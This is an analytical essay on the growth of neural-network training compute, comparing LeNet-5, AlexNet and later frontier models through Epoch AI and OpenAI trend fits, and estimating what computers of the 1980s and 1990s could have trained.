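The follow-up work is firmer evidence. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a similar network on 14 million words of news text for five epochs, which took about three weeks on 40 processors. They split the output layer among the processors and computed all of it for every word. Their formula gives about 12 million multiply-adds per word, so at six FLOP each the run took 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 1.7 × 10¹⁵, which matches a count of two FLOP per connection that leaves out the backward pass.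 The larger number is 2.0 orders of magnitude below AlexNet, so by 2003 a neural network had been trained with about a hundredth of AlexNet's compute, even if the entry for 2000 is too high.

These models could use so much compute partly because training examples were plentiful. The correct answer in ordinary text is the next word, so nobody has to label anything. Counting repeats, the network of 2000 processed about 320 million words, three times as many examples as AlexNet's 108 million. It still used less compute because it had far fewer connections.

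Only four 1990s networks on the list used more than 10¹³ FLOP, and three of them had a similar advantage. TD-Gammon made its own examples by playing, a program generated the LSTM's practice sequences, and the text-compression network learned to predict the next character, so its text needed no labels. The fourth, a Bell Laboratories network that checked signatures, needed people to collect its examples. Four cases cannot prove much, but they fit the idea that a shortage of labelled pictures, as well as slow machines, kept image networks small.

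### Where the factor of 200,000 comes from

Training compute is the product of network size, the number of training images and the number of epochs, so the ratio between LeNet-5 and AlexNet splits into those three factors.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections per image | 345,308 | 750 million | 2,170 | 3.3 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 | 1.3 |
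| Epochs | 20 | 90 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 195,000 | 5.3 |

The product is slightly larger than the ratio of 170,000 from Epoch AI's figures, mainly because Epoch AI's total for LeNet-5 is 13% higher. Other counts of the connections agree closely. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey of hardware for neural networks, gives 341,000 multiply-adds per image for LeNet-5 and 724 million for AlexNet, a ratio of 2,120.

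AlexNet has about a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5 and uses each weight about twice as often per image. The extra use comes from the convolutional layers, which hold only 4% of AlexNet's weights but do 92% of its multiply-adds, according to *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016). Each convolutional weight takes part in about 290 multiply-adds per image, compared with about 110 in LeNet-5, because AlexNet's images are larger and each filter is applied at more positions.

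The networks therefore differ in size partly because AlexNet's task was harder. Telling a thousand kinds of object apart in colour photographs takes a bigger network than telling ten digits apart, as *Hardware for Machine Learning* also points out. The ratio of 2,170 does not mean that LeNet-5 needed that much more compute to read digits.

The factor of 20 comes from AlexNet's larger training set. More images increase training compute because each one has to go through the network, but a faster computer in 1998 would not have provided more labelled photographs. If AlexNet had trained on 60,000 photographs for the same 90 epochs, it would have needed about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the gap to LeNet-5 would have been 4.0 orders of magnitude.

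More data can also improve a network without more compute. Adding distorted digits lowered LeNet-5's error without longer training. LeCun and colleagues kept the run at 1.2 million presentations, so the network saw each image about twice instead of twenty times. They also trained it on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 real digits and concluded from the error curves that a larger set would have helped.

Only the factor of 4.5 in epochs depends purely on machine time, since anyone with a faster computer can make more passes through the same images. But LeNet-5 had stopped improving on test images well before its last pass.

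Network size and data are also hard to separate, because researchers chose the size of a network to suit the data they had. LeCun and colleagues tuned LeNet-1 to the size of their zip-code collection, and they designed its larger successors after finding that it was too small to make full use of 60,000 digits. They wrote that larger recognisers "in turn require larger training sets". Their reasoning rested on a rule from statistical learning theory,

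E_test − E_train ≈ k (h / P)^α,

where the left side is the difference between the error on new examples and the error on the training examples, P is the number of training examples, h is the network's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. On this rule, a network with a thousand times the capacity needs a thousand times the examples to keep the same difference.

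LeNet-5 had one weight per training image, and AlexNet had 50. If capacity depended only on the number of weights, AlexNet should have memorised its training set and done badly on new photographs. Dropout helped to prevent this, but results from 1998 had already suggested that counting weights was too pessimistic. LeCun and colleagues trained an ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units, or about 13 weights per training image. Its test error was 4.5%, slightly better than the 4.7% of a network with 300 hidden units. They called the good results of such oversized networks "somewhat of a mystery" and guessed that the training procedure kept the weights small.

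With the compute of 2012, somebody in 1998 could probably have trained a much larger network than the rule allowed without ruining it. But the results from 1998 suggest that the extra size would have helped fully connected networks little. Tripling the hidden layer lowered the error by 0.2 percentage points, while switching to the convolutional LeNet-5, which had less than a tenth as many weights, cut it to 0.95%.

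### The same task at different dates

Comparing networks trained on the same task at different times also keeps the data constant. MNIST, the set of digits that LeNet-5 learned to read, still had 60,000 training images in 2011. That year IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, trained a committee of convolutional networks on it, using four GPUs and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is nearly 19,000 times LeNet-5's training compute, a difference of 4.3 orders of magnitude.

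Training compute grew similarly on the toy photographs, from 9.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the New York University network of 2004 to 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for an IDSIA network of 2011, or 4.4 orders of magnitude in seven years.

Most of the increase in training compute between LeNet-5 and AlexNet was thus possible without a new labelled dataset, and by 2011 researchers were already using compute on that scale to train networks on digits. The best error rate on MNIST fell over the same period, but we cannot credit all of the improvement to extra compute, because the later systems also combined several networks and used better training methods.

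### How networks got onto the list

The gaps above depend on which old networks were recorded. The *Inclusion* section of Epoch AI's documentation describes the record before 2010 as "quite sparse". In June 2026 Epoch's database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 later ones. The staff did not search the early period systematically and mostly took models that textbooks and review articles mention.

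Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, had over a million monthly users, or mattered historically. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than a million dollars at 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The cost rule brings in recent models because they used a lot of compute, but networks that trained for a few days on a workstation have to meet one of the other criteria.

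A small network can become better known than a larger one because researchers cite a paper for its idea, and a demonstration on a toy problem is often enough to establish one, as with backpropagation in 1986. A large network with no new idea gets few citations and no mention in textbooks. In its 2022 paper, Epoch AI also warned that it had less data on commercial systems than on academic ones, and that some papers omit details such as training time.

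Networks missing from the list would affect the comparisons differently. The gap of 5.2 orders of magnitude between LeNet-5 and AlexNet would not change. The gap of 4.2 orders between AlexNet and the largest network of the 1990s is an upper limit, provided that the LSTM estimate is right, because finding a larger network could only shrink it. The median gap of 6.4 orders is the least reliable because it could move either way. Forgotten student projects would lower the median compute, while forgotten industrial systems would raise it.

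Hindsight also influences the choice of LeNet-5 as the starting point. It is the obvious ancestor because AlexNet was convolutional too. If a recurrent network had made the breakthrough, writers would probably start from the 1997 LSTM, and the gap in training compute would be ten times smaller.

Even among the networks on the list, many have no compute estimate, including 13 of the 34 entries from the 1990s. The worst gap is in the years when interest in deep networks revived. Between the end of June 2006 and the start of June 2009, the list has an estimate for just one neural network, a small one at 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP. The University of Toronto's deep belief networks of 2006, which helped start the revival, have no estimate. The first large estimate after the gap is for Stanford's GPU-trained deep belief network of 2009, which had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet, but used about 1/470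 as much compute.

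## Growth in training compute before and after 2010

Because a growth rate calculated from two networks depends heavily on which two are chosen, researchers fit a trend line to many systems. They usually find that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. The six-month figure has stayed about the same as more data have been added, at least for the years to 2024. The 20-month figure originally came from a trend line fitted to 19 systems spread over 58 years. The 62 estimates now available give nearly the same figure, but they suggest that growth was far from steady in that period.

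### Fitting a trend line

If training compute grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The model is

log₁₀ C = a + b t,

where C is a system's training compute in FLOP, t is its publication date in years, and b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Least squares picks the values of a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. A doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, so

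doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / b.

A slope of 0.17 orders of magnitude per year gives a doubling time of 21 months, and a slope of 0.6 gives six months. The trend line runs through the middle of the points, so it describes the typical notable system of a given year, not the largest.

Epoch AI used a bootstrap in its 2022 paper to estimate how uncertain its slopes were. A program draws systems at random from the dataset, putting each one back, until it has a new sample of the same size, so some systems appear more than once and others not at all. It then multiplies each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates, and fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the slopes give the 95% confidence interval.

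Epoch AI also removed systems with unusually low compute before fitting. It compared the logarithm of each system's compute with those of systems published within a year and a half of it, and dropped any more than two standard deviations below their average. This removed five of the 123 systems, many of them from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek. Epoch AI kept the unusually large systems because it was interested in systems that pushed the limits of compute.

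| Analysis | Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 | not given |
| OpenAI, 2019 | 1959–2012 | about 10 | about 24 | not given |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2010–2022, all systems | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2010–2022, without the very large systems | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
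| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2015–2022, very large systems only | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

### How firm the slope before 2010 is

Nineteen data points is a small sample for a trend over six decades. Epoch AI's paper rounds the doubling time to 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. Human Progress, a website about long-run trends, still repeats the figure of 21 months from the statistics site Our World in Data, whose text dates from the end of 2023 or later.

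The Epoch AI dataset now has 62 dated estimates from before 2010, enough to fit the line again. The table below gives ordinary least-squares fits to those estimates, with no outliers removed.

| Estimates included | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1950–2009 | 62 | 20.5 | 17–25 |
| All except the two word-count language models of 2007 | 60 | 21.7 | 19–26 |
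| 1986–2009 | 49 | 14.5 | 11–20 |
| 1986–2009, except the two word-count models | 47 | 16.3 | 13–23 |
| 1957–1983 | 12 | 76 | from shrinking to 22 |

With three times as many estimates, the doubling time over the whole period differs from the old figure by less than a month and has a narrower interval. Epoch AI had expected a larger sample to lengthen the doubling time slightly, because small recent experiments are easier to find than small old ones. The intervals in the table are probably a little too narrow, because they are calculated as if the points were independent, but some come in near-identical groups, such as the two entries for NETtalk.

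A typical system lies a factor of about 70 above or below the line, far more than the factor of two that Epoch AI allowed for in its bootstrap. Correcting the inflated entry for the zip-code network leaves the 1950–2009 slope unchanged and shortens the doubling time for 1986–2009 by less than half a month. However, a bootstrap would not reveal a bias shared by most of the early estimates.

The single steady trend is the weaker part of the old result. All five estimates from 1975 to 1986 lie below the long-run line, while most of those from 1959 to 1966 lie above it. The perceptron of 1960 took slightly more compute than the backpropagation network of 1986, so by that comparison compute did not grow for a quarter of a century. Growth then picked up, with a doubling time of about 15 months from 1986 to 2009, although the exact value depends on a few unusual systems. For example, dropping a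 tiny graph neural network from 2008, which would fail Epoch AI's outlier test, shortens the doubling time from 14.5 months to 13.

The twelve data points make gradual acceleration look at least as plausible as a slow era followed by a fast one, though they are too few to prove that training compute did not grow between 1957 and 1983. In 2024, after noting how much the growth rate had changed around 2010, Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth had accelerated smoothly, but left it for later work.

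### Comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often treat it as a statement about computing speed. OpenAI and Epoch AI both describe growth in training compute before the break as roughly in line with Moore's law.

The comparison is loose because Moore's law has no single agreed rate. OpenAI originally compared its trend with an 18-month doubling time, according to the wording preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), while Epoch AI used two years. Over 58 years, an 18-month doubling time produces about 800 times as much growth as a two-year one, yet both fall within Epoch AI's interval of 17 to 29 months. The data therefore show that training compute and chips grew at similar rates over the long run, but not that training compute followed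 chips from decade to decade. The flat stretch before the mid-1980s suggests that it did not.

After 2010, training compute grew far faster than a doubling every two years or every 18 months, so the choice between those rates makes no practical difference. Between 2010 and 2022, the first rate would have multiplied compute by 64 and the second by 256. Epoch AI's fitted line for all systems rose from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP over the same period, a factor of 60 million.

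### AI winters

Funding and interest in AI collapsed during periods known as AI winters, usually dated to the mid-1970s and the years around 1990. In its 2019 addendum, OpenAI remarked that the winters and the periods of excitement seemed to have had little effect on the compute used for training, although the history of investment in AI is usually described as a series of booms and busts.

The data behind this remark are sparse, especially for the 1970s. OpenAI had data on about ten older systems. Even Epoch AI's larger dataset has an estimate for only one system published between the end of 1966 and the spring of 1980, a Japanese network from 1975 called the Cognitron. Training it took 5.2 × 10⁶ FLOP, about 140 times less than the perceptron of 1960. One estimate is too little to show whether the first AI winter reduced compute.

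The remark is better supported for the AI winter around 1990. The dataset has 21 estimates from the 1990s alone, and the trend from 1986 onwards rises through them with no visible dip. TD-Gammon, which appeared in 1992, used more training compute than any earlier system on the list.

The remark also concerns only the size of training runs successful enough to be remembered. A funding cut that halved the number of projects but left each remaining one with the same computer would not change the curve. OpenAI suggested that the slow trend reflected both the limits of the available machines and the willingness to spend on larger experiments. If spending had been the main limit, one would expect the AI winters to be visible in the curve, but none is visible after 1986. This fits the compute-bottleneck thesis, but it would fit equally well if researchers had used whatever workstation they had,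 whether or not a bigger one would have helped.

### Dating the break

OpenAI dates the change in growth rate to 2012, and Epoch AI dates it to 2010. OpenAI had started its 2018 series at 2012, with AlexNet, before it had older data for comparison. Epoch AI chose 2010 mostly on historical grounds.

It argues that the features people associate with AlexNet existed before it. Researchers had described the benefits of GPUs for machine learning in 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. By 2010, some networks had as many as nine hidden layers, making them slightly deeper than AlexNet. Neural networks had already beaten the previous best results on MNIST and on a language task that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Leading speech recognition groups had also started using deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its contest.

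OpenAI wrote that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, while Epoch AI wrote that by 2010 it was already common for training large models. Both may be right if only a few teams with the largest networks had adopted GPUs. The examples Epoch AI gives come from a handful of groups.

Placing the break in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes the growth rates. With a 2010 break, training compute doubled every 21.3 months before and every 5.6 months after. With a 2012 break, the doubling times are 19.6 and 5.7 months. Epoch AI saw no sudden jump that would show which year is right.

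The fitted lines, however, give some support to the earlier date. With a break in 2010, the slow line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the fast line starts at 10¹⁵, five times higher. With a break in 2012, the slow line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the fast line starts at 10¹⁷, about 33 times higher. A gap that large means that much of the acceleration had already happened by 2012, whereas the gap in 2010 is well within the scatter of the points.

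AlexNet used about 500 times as much compute as the 1950–2009 trend line would predict for September 2012, and about six times as much as Epoch AI's trend line for the period that starts with AlexNet. Because it is the most famous system of its time, it makes the break in the trend look sharper and later than it does in the full dataset.

### Why the doubling times after 2012 disagree

A doubling time of 3.4 months means compute grows more than elevenfold each year. At 5.7 months, it grows a little over fourfold. Over six years, total growth under the two rates differs by a factor of several hundred, so the choice of figure matters for forecasts. Epoch AI estimated that analyses relying on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

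OpenAI's choice of systems cannot be the main reason it found such fast growth. It picked well-known systems that "used a lot of compute for their time", which could have made growth look faster, but Epoch AI's broader sample reproduces the result over the same years. The 31 systems in that sample from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing system of December 2017, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2.

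The doubling time therefore depends on the years chosen. It was 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, but 5.7 months for the whole period from AlexNet to 2022, which is longer than in either part. This can happen because the trend lines for the two parts do not meet. The 2012–2017 line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the 2017–2022 line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that. Several extraordinarily large DeepMind systems from just before the split, including the AlphaGo programs that played the board game Go, pull the end of the earlier line upwards.

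Epoch AI preferred to explain this by two separate trends. Training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months throughout. From late 2015, a few large companies also trained systems that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and compute for these systems doubled only about every ten months. On this reading, OpenAI mixed the two groups just as the large one appeared and mistook the jump between them for faster growth.

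The evidence for two trends is suggestive at best. Epoch AI first decided by eye which systems belonged to the large group, then looked for a threshold to select them automatically. It also tried lower thresholds, and the doubling time for the large systems ranged from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slope does not depend much on the cut-off. But this does not test whether there are two groups, because any rule that picks out the highest points will produce a separate, higher line. Epoch AI said it was not confident in the distinction.

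The AlphaGo systems strongly affect estimates of growth in training compute. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), equivalent to a doubling every 3.4 months, the same rate as its fitted trend. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, cited by Epoch AI, found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, compute would take more than four years to double.

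Doubling times vary less by type of system, at least where there is enough data. For 2009–2022, Epoch AI found that training compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language. It found no reliable trend for games, where the interval around its estimate ranges from shrinking compute to a doubling every 35.5 months.

### Growth since 2022

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in its 2022 paper. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. This was almost the same as the 2022 estimate. In the two years after the 2022 paper, compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to tell whether growth had changed.

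Epoch AI also measured growth at the frontier, which it now defined as models that were among the ten largest when they came out, replacing the threshold it had used in 2022. The new definition gave a faster growth rate, a factor of 5.3 a year for 2010–2024. This change explains why the training compute of very large systems appeared to double every ten months in one Epoch AI publication and about every five months in the next.

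Growth in compute at the frontier slowed around 2018, though Epoch AI is confident in the slowdown but not in its date or size. It compared a straight line with a line that bends once, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored better in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. After the bend, frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. This fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI found no reliable bend when it ran the same test on notable models as a whole.

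Training compute for language models grew much faster, by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, because they started small and were catching up. Once the largest of them reached the frontier around mid-2020, growth slowed to about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI checked these rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in May 2020. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest model would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ by that December, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. It recommended four- to fivefold growth per year as the summary figure.

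Later publications changed the estimates little. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute at 4.4 times a year for notable models. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated roughly five times a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval four to six). *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a lower figure of 3.5, the product of growth in spending (2.6 times a year) and growth in the computation a dollar buys (1.35 times). Redwood left out the effect of longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, so the two groups' estimates may be compatible. Epoch AI also expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

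Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, one would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but no such model is publicly known.

Part of the reason may be a real slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find the best training method. Estimates of training compute usually leave these experiments out because they count only the final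 run.

Secrecy is the other likely reason. Most leading companies do not publish training compute, though Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they know the figures and could release them right away. Where developers give too little information, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and gives no figure for them. The estimates also cannot serve as evidence that more compute improves performance, because they assume that it does.

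Hardware figures are easier to find and show slower growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and that the record for the largest single data centre doubles every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, as runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, but not indefinitely.

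### Pairs of networks and fitted trends

Comparisons between the old networks and AlexNet usually use two points. The table shows the doubling times for different pairs, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| From | To | Orders of magnitude | Years | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | LeNet-5 (1998) | 2.0 | 11.4 | 21 |
| NETtalk (1987) | AlexNet (2012) | 7.2 | 25.3 | 13 |
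| System 11 (1996) | AlexNet (2012) | 7.3 | 16.3 | 8 |
| LSTM (1997) | AlexNet (2012) | 4.2 | 14.9 | 13 |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | 5.2 | 13.9 | 10 |
| Neural language model (2000) | AlexNet (2012) | 1.9 | 11.8 | 23 |
| AlexNet (2012) | Grok 4 (2025) | 9.0 | 12.8 | 5 |

The doubling time of training compute up to AlexNet ranges from 8 to 23 months, depending on the starting network. Growth appears no faster than Moore's law if measured from the neural language model of 2000, but starting from the face detector System 11 suggests that it had nearly reached the modern pace by the late 1990s.

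The 21-month doubling time between NETtalk and LeNet-5 matches the long-run trend because both networks happen to lie almost exactly on the fitted line. The points scatter widely, so two networks chosen at random would seldom match the trend this closely.

Training compute doubled every ten months on average between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, but growth was slower than this for eleven years and then faster for nearly three. At the fitted rates, those years account for about 12 of the 17 doublings between the two networks. The other five come from the small step between the fitted lines and from AlexNet using an unusually large amount of compute for its time.

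AlexNet and Grok 4 make a more even comparison, since each was at or near the top in training compute when it appeared. Compute grew 5.1 times a year between them, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.3 for frontier models from 2010 to 2024. From NETtalk to AlexNet it grew 1.9 times a year. Training compute rose by nine orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, compared with seven in the 25 years before it, and the last two or three of those 25 years were part of the faster period.

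## What the computers of the time could have trained

A network's training compute can stay small because no machine is fast enough to do more, or because the fast machines are used for other work. Speed measurements from the period suggest that the second reason explains most of the gap in training compute between the old networks and AlexNet, although much of the computing power on those machines was expensive, hard to program or closed to outsiders.

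### The machines of the 1980s

Researchers compared computers by connection updates per second. One update is the forward and backward passes for a single connection, which take about six FLOP by the rule of thumb. The usual benchmark was a version of NETtalk with 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections.

Minicomputers such as the VAX and desktop workstations from Sun performed a few tens of thousands of updates per second. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, reported 17 million updates per second on Warp, a machine with ten processors in a row that cost about $350,000. That was 340 times the speed of Sejnowski and Rosenberg's program on a Ridge 32, a computer comparable to the VAX.

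The Connection Machine had up to 65,536 very simple processors. An early program for its first model, the CM-1, gave each weight its own processor, so the small NETtalk network could use at most a quarter of a full-sized machine. The program ran at 2.6 million updates per second. For the next model, the CM-2, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues calculated a speed of 40 million updates per second from a test on a sixteenth of the machine (*An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*).

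The fastest result came from GF11, an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors. Witbrock and Zagha reached 901 million updates per second with the 356 processors that worked at the time (*An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, 1989). They put this at 3.8 billion FLOP/s, just over half the peak speed of those processors.

The last two columns of the table show the number of updates in NETtalk's best-known run (4.7 × 10⁹) and in LeNet-5's run (4.1 × 10¹¹), each divided by the machine's speed.

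| Machine | Million updates per second | NETtalk's run | LeNet-5's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 minicomputer | 0.027 | 2 days | 6 months |
| Sun 3/160 workstation with arithmetic accelerator | 0.034 | 38 hours | 5 months |
| Convex C-1 vector computer | 1.8 | 43 minutes | 2.7 days |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 11 minutes | 16 hours |
| Warp | 17 | 5 minutes | 7 hours |
| CM-2 | 40 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
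| GF11 | 901 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Silicon Graphics server, one processor (1998) | 1.9 | 40 minutes | 2.5 days |

The last row comes from the actual training of LeNet-5, which took two to three days. The other LeNet-5 times are probably about a quarter too short, because the benchmark network has nearly nine-tenths of its connections in the first layer, where the backward pass takes less computation. Also, nobody had tested these programs on convolutional layers.

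Several companies also sold hardware made for neural networks, such as the ANZA Plus and SAIC's Sigma-1. Zhang and colleagues list speeds of 5 to 10 million connections per second for these products, but the speeds are mostly for the forward pass alone and can't be reliably converted to training speeds. Their figure is 2 times the training speed in Witbrock and Zagha's table for the Convex C-1 and 33 times for the VAX 8600. A product rated at 10 million could therefore have trained at anywhere from 0.3 to 5 million updates per second.

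### How often the weights change

A faster computer does not always train a network faster, because training speed also depends on how often the processors have to exchange results. On GF11, each processor held a complete copy of the network and added up the weight changes for its own share of the examples. The processors then pooled their totals, and every copy made the same update. For the benchmark, they pooled totals only once per epoch, after 12,022 examples.

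Pooling once per epoch suits NETtalk badly. A network that updates its weights after every example can learn the task in ten passes, but pooling once per epoch would allow only ten updates in those passes. Witbrock and Zagha conceded that their program might conceivably take longer to learn NETtalk than one on a slower machine. They estimated that pooling after every 512 examples would cut the speed of 512 processors from 1.2 billion updates per second to about 180 million.

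Warp lost less in this way. Nine of its ten processors handled ten examples each while the tenth collected the weight changes, so Warp updated the weights after every 90 examples.

### Large runs that are missing from the lists

Pomerleau and colleagues used Warp to train a network to steer a van. The network had 105,084 connections and was trained on 50,000 computer-generated pictures of roads for 40 passes, which took 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP. That is half the compute used to train LeNet-5 ten years later, and Warp finished in about three and a half hours.

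A speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon used even more compute. According to Witbrock and Zagha, a typical training run made about 10,000 passes through the data and took a week on a Convex C-1. At the benchmark speed, a week gives 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP, about two and a half times LeNet-5's total. This estimate is based on machine time, so it may be too high, but it uses the measured training speed, not the machine's peak.

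Epoch AI's list includes neither the zip-code network nor LeNet-1. Based on their operation counts, training each one used more compute than training any neural network that the list records from the 1980s.

LeCun's group estimated that training LeNet-5 in 1989 would have taken several weeks. That is right for a workstation, since the run would have taken about six weeks at the speed of the SPARCstation that trained LeNet-1. On Warp it would have taken less than a working day, if the machine had handled convolutional layers as well as it handled NETtalk. The digit images would have been harder to get than the computing power, because the 60,000-image training set did not exist yet.

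### AlexNet on the computers of 1997

LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 on one 200 MHz R10000 processor in a Silicon Graphics Origin 2000 server. Training took two to three days, and at the midpoint of that range, the processor averaged 11.5 million FLOP/s. At that speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have taken about 1,300 years. The R10000 could complete one addition and one multiplication per clock cycle, so its peak was 400 million FLOP/s. Even at that peak, training AlexNet would have taken 37 years.

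The fastest computer of the time was ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Department of Energy to simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, it had 9,072 Pentium Pro processors, a peak of 1.8 trillion FLOP/s and a price of $55 million. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its speed on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of linear equations, as 1.068 trillion FLOP/s. At one trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic for training AlexNet would take five and a half days, about as long as training took on the two GPUs in 2012.

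A more realistic guess is a tenth of that speed, which would stretch the run to nearly two months. The GF11 estimate for pooling after every 512 examples is about 7% of peak speed. AlexNet's weights changed after every 128 images. ASCI Red would have had about 70 processors for each image in such a batch, so a programmer would have had to divide the work on each image among them or use far larger batches, which might have changed how well the network learned.

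Memory would also have been a problem. Sandia National Laboratories gives the machine's total as nearly 600 GB, about 65 MB per processor. TOP500 gives 1,212 GB, perhaps for a later configuration. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 MB at four bytes each, so a processor could not have held its own copy of the network, as each did on GF11, and the network would have had to be spread across several. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, because their network did not fit into the 3 GB of one graphics card. They put half on each of two cards and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. A version that fit on one card, with half as many sheets in most convolutional layers, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher.

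By 1997, a supercomputer could store AlexNet's training photographs. The 1.2 million images, at 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, take up 236 GB uncompressed, and ASCI Red had 12.5 terabytes of disk. GF11 had 4.5 GB, enough for 2% of them. GF11's training program also had room for at most about 175,000 weights, which is enough for LeNet-5, but AlexNet has 340 times that many.

ASCI Red cost $55 million, or about $19,000 a day over its eight years of service. At that rate, a 54-day run would have cost about $1 million, before electricity, staff and upgrades. AlexNet needed two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. The price of a million FLOP/s of peak speed had already fallen from about $3,500 on Warp in 1988 to $31 on ASCI Red.

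Access was restricted but not impossible. As an installation test, Sandia simulated a one-kilometre comet hitting the ocean, which took 48 hours on 1,500 processors. At peak speed, those processors could have done 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that time, 20,000 times what LeNet-5 used a year later. The laboratory could use compute on this scale for a demonstration, but training a neural network would have needed a sponsor who expected useful results, and in 1997 nobody had a million labelled photographs to train it on.

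### Compute that existed and compute that did not

The next table shows how much arithmetic each machine could have done in 60 days. It uses the speeds that Warp and GF11 reached on NETtalk and the conservative speed estimate given above for ASCI Red.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 60 days | Largest known neural network run of the period (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, 1988 | 7.2 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹² (speech recogniser) | 60 |
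| GF11, 1989 | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10¹² (speech recogniser) | 3,000 |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹³ (LSTM) | 16,000 |

The 1989 speech recogniser's training compute was 4.9 orders of magnitude below AlexNet's. GF11 could have covered about 3.5 of those orders in two months, leaving 1.4 out of reach. By 1997, one machine could have closed the whole gap. The GF11 estimate is the most generous, since it assumes one update per epoch and two months of uninterrupted running, and the machine's disk system was not working when Witbrock and Zagha ran their tests. With frequent updates, GF11's total would fall by a factor of five or more.

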